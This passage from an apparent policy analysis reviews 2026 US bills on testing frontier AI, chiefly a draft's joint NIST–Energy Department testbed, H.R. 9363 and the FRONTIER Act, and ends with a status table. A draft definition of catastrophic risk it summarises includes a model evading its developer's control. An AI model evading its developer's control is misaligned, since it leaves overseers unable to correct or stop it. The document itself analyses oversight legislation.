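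The Energy Department could still protect itself, because Section 401 allows the program to use the laboratories but does not require them to be available. A laboratory that expected no payment could decline NIST's requests, so Commerce would do better to waive payment rarely. The draft treats payment and a written agreement as separate requirements, so Commerce could waive payment and still keep the agreement. An agreement that fixed the dates and staff for a test would be useful even without payment.

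The other omissions would have less effect. Companies could keep their trade secrets without the omitted protection clause, because Section 401 gives the agencies no power to demand information. Omitting the definition of a testbed removes the requirement for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable" testing, but a separate provision still requires reproducible tests where practicable.

### The testbed and the duties on developers

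The draft's first title gives frontier developers duties concerning transparency and audits by licensed private organizations. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year.

The auditors would check a developer's compliance and judge whether its safety plans adequately address catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's model would have to contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its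 developer's control.

The joint testbed would examine many of the same dangers, but Section 401 does not connect it to the audits, and no developer would have to submit a model to it. Suppose a developer tells its auditor that a new model gives no useful help with nerve agents. The auditor can read the developer's test results but probably has no chemists with security clearances to repeat the test. The joint program could have such chemists, but Section 401 gives the auditor no right to ask for their help. The agencies could offer this help voluntarily, since the program is meant to encourage independent testers, but it would be better to let auditors refer hard cases to the testbed.

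Elsewhere in the draft, Obernolte and Trahan were willing to make companies share their models. Section 311 would require the largest developers to give maintainers of critical open-source software access to certain models so that they can find and fix security flaws. The requirement would cover models that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency finds to have cybersecurity or software engineering capabilities, and it would expire after three years. A volunteer maintaining a widely used program could have a right to use a model, while NIST and the National Laboratories would need the developer's consent to test that model before release. Maintainers urgently need access because attackers can use the same models to look for flaws, but the case for giving government weapons experts access is at least as strong.

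Obernolte introduced the developer duties separately on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Trahan and four other cosponsors. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' summary lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. The article does not mention a testbed. There is no sign that Obernolte and Trahan have introduced the rest of the draft.

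### H.R. 9363 puts CAISI into law without a testbed

Obernolte also introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on June 18, 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later.

H.R. 9363 would put CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, but it would not create a joint testbed. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the center would make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their systems for risks that include hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These evaluations could be classified. The Secretary of Energy appears only in a list of officials whom the center's director must consult.

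The bill's duty to consult the Energy Department is weaker than anything in the TEST AI Act. The director could ask the department for its views on a nuclear-related AI test, ignore them and run the test without the department's involvement. The bill also gives the center no right to use the National Laboratories' experts or computers. The center would still need them for nuclear work and would have to rely on the departments' nonbinding 2024 memorandum for access.

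The committee amended the bill before approving it, but did not change this. The amendments deal with standards for AI agents, research on explaining how AI systems work, and trends in AI that does AI research by itself. The committee also approved H.R. 9372, which pairs NIST with the Energy Department, but that bill is about how to measure the energy and water that data centers use.

Obernolte knew about the joint testbed, because he had released his draft two weeks before introducing H.R. 9363. He may have left the testbed out to keep the bill easy to pass. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, as saying at the session that members should authorize CAISI in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". Babin was speaking about funding, but the same caution would apply to a program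 that needs another department's money and staff.

H.R. 9363 authorizes funding, which no version of the TEST AI Act does. It would allow $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress provided for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules. The center would expire five years after enactment, so if the bill became law this month, the center would close about two months into the last year of its authorized funding.

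The bill would also protect more of NIST's current work than the 2025 text of the TEST AI Act would. It covers tests of advanced models for weapons risks, whether or not a federal agency uses the model. It would let the director publish evaluations of these models, which officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing. The yearly report to Congress that it requires would have to cover the center's consultations with the Energy Department and other agencies, so members could at least ask why the department had stopped taking part.

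### Other places a testbed could have gone

In April, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced another broad bill that would put CAISI into law, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, H.R. 8516 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require NIST's director to coordinate with the Secretary of Energy in setting up the center, a somewhat stronger duty than consulting. The bill's table of contents lists a separate AI research program for the Energy Department but no joint testbed.

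The annual defense authorization act is a more promising route for a bill that can't get time on the Senate floor. NIST's basic mission in AI became law as part of an earlier one. Congress passed the fiscal 2026 act in December 2025. Young and Cantwell proposed their testbed program again two months later, which suggests that the act had not created it.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) includes a water projects bill and a forestry bill, so it could also have included an AI testbed. Its research title lists regional test hubs and a pilot program on data security for AI systems, but no testbed run by NIST and the Energy Department. However,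 that title covers the Defense Department, and a joint testbed would fit better in the divisions on the Energy Department's national security work or on "Other Matters", so the act may still contain one.

Cantwell's October 2026 framework would make testing compulsory and add independent audits, whereas S. 3952, which she cosponsored in February, offers developers a voluntary test. Roll Call's account of the framework's six points does not mention a joint testbed. If Cantwell turns the framework into legislation, she could include the testbed from S. 3952, but compulsory tests of every frontier model would need far more money and laboratory time than that bill provides.

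Senate Majority Leader John Thune has also said he is working on an AI bill, in negotiations that do not include Cantwell. He helped write the joint pilot in the 2024 text of the TEST AI Act, so he may be open to including one in his bill. But the act was one small bill among many, and he did not sponsor its successor.

### Where the measures stand in December 2026

The table gives the latest stage on record for each measure. The TEST AI Act itself, S. 1633, is included for comparison.

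| Measure | Joint testbed | Latest stage on record | When this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1633, TEST AI Act | A pilot led by NIST, coordinating with the Energy Department | In committee | Lapses |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes, section 102 | In committee | Lapses |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, section 401 | Discussion draft, June 4 | Nothing to lapse |
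| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | No | Approved by committee, June 25 | Lapses |
| H.R. 8516, American Leadership in AI Act | None in the table of contents | Introduced, April 27 | Lapses |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | None mentioned in reports of the sponsors' summary | Introduced, July 23 | Lapses |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 | None in the research title | Final version released, December 8 | Lapses unless enacted |
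| Cantwell's framework | None reported | Principles without legislative text, October 7 | Nothing to lapse |

S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress about bills. Its last recorded action was an order for a "star print", a corrected printing of the text. The last action on H.R. 9363 listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the committee's approval in June.

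Any of these bills could still pass in the last weeks of the session, most plausibly as part of a larger bill, but the final defense text was the obvious opportunity for that. If they lapse, even H.R. 9363, which had a 29–0 vote, would have to start again in committee. The end of this Congress would not affect the two departments' memorandum or NIST's existing permission to build AI testbeds.
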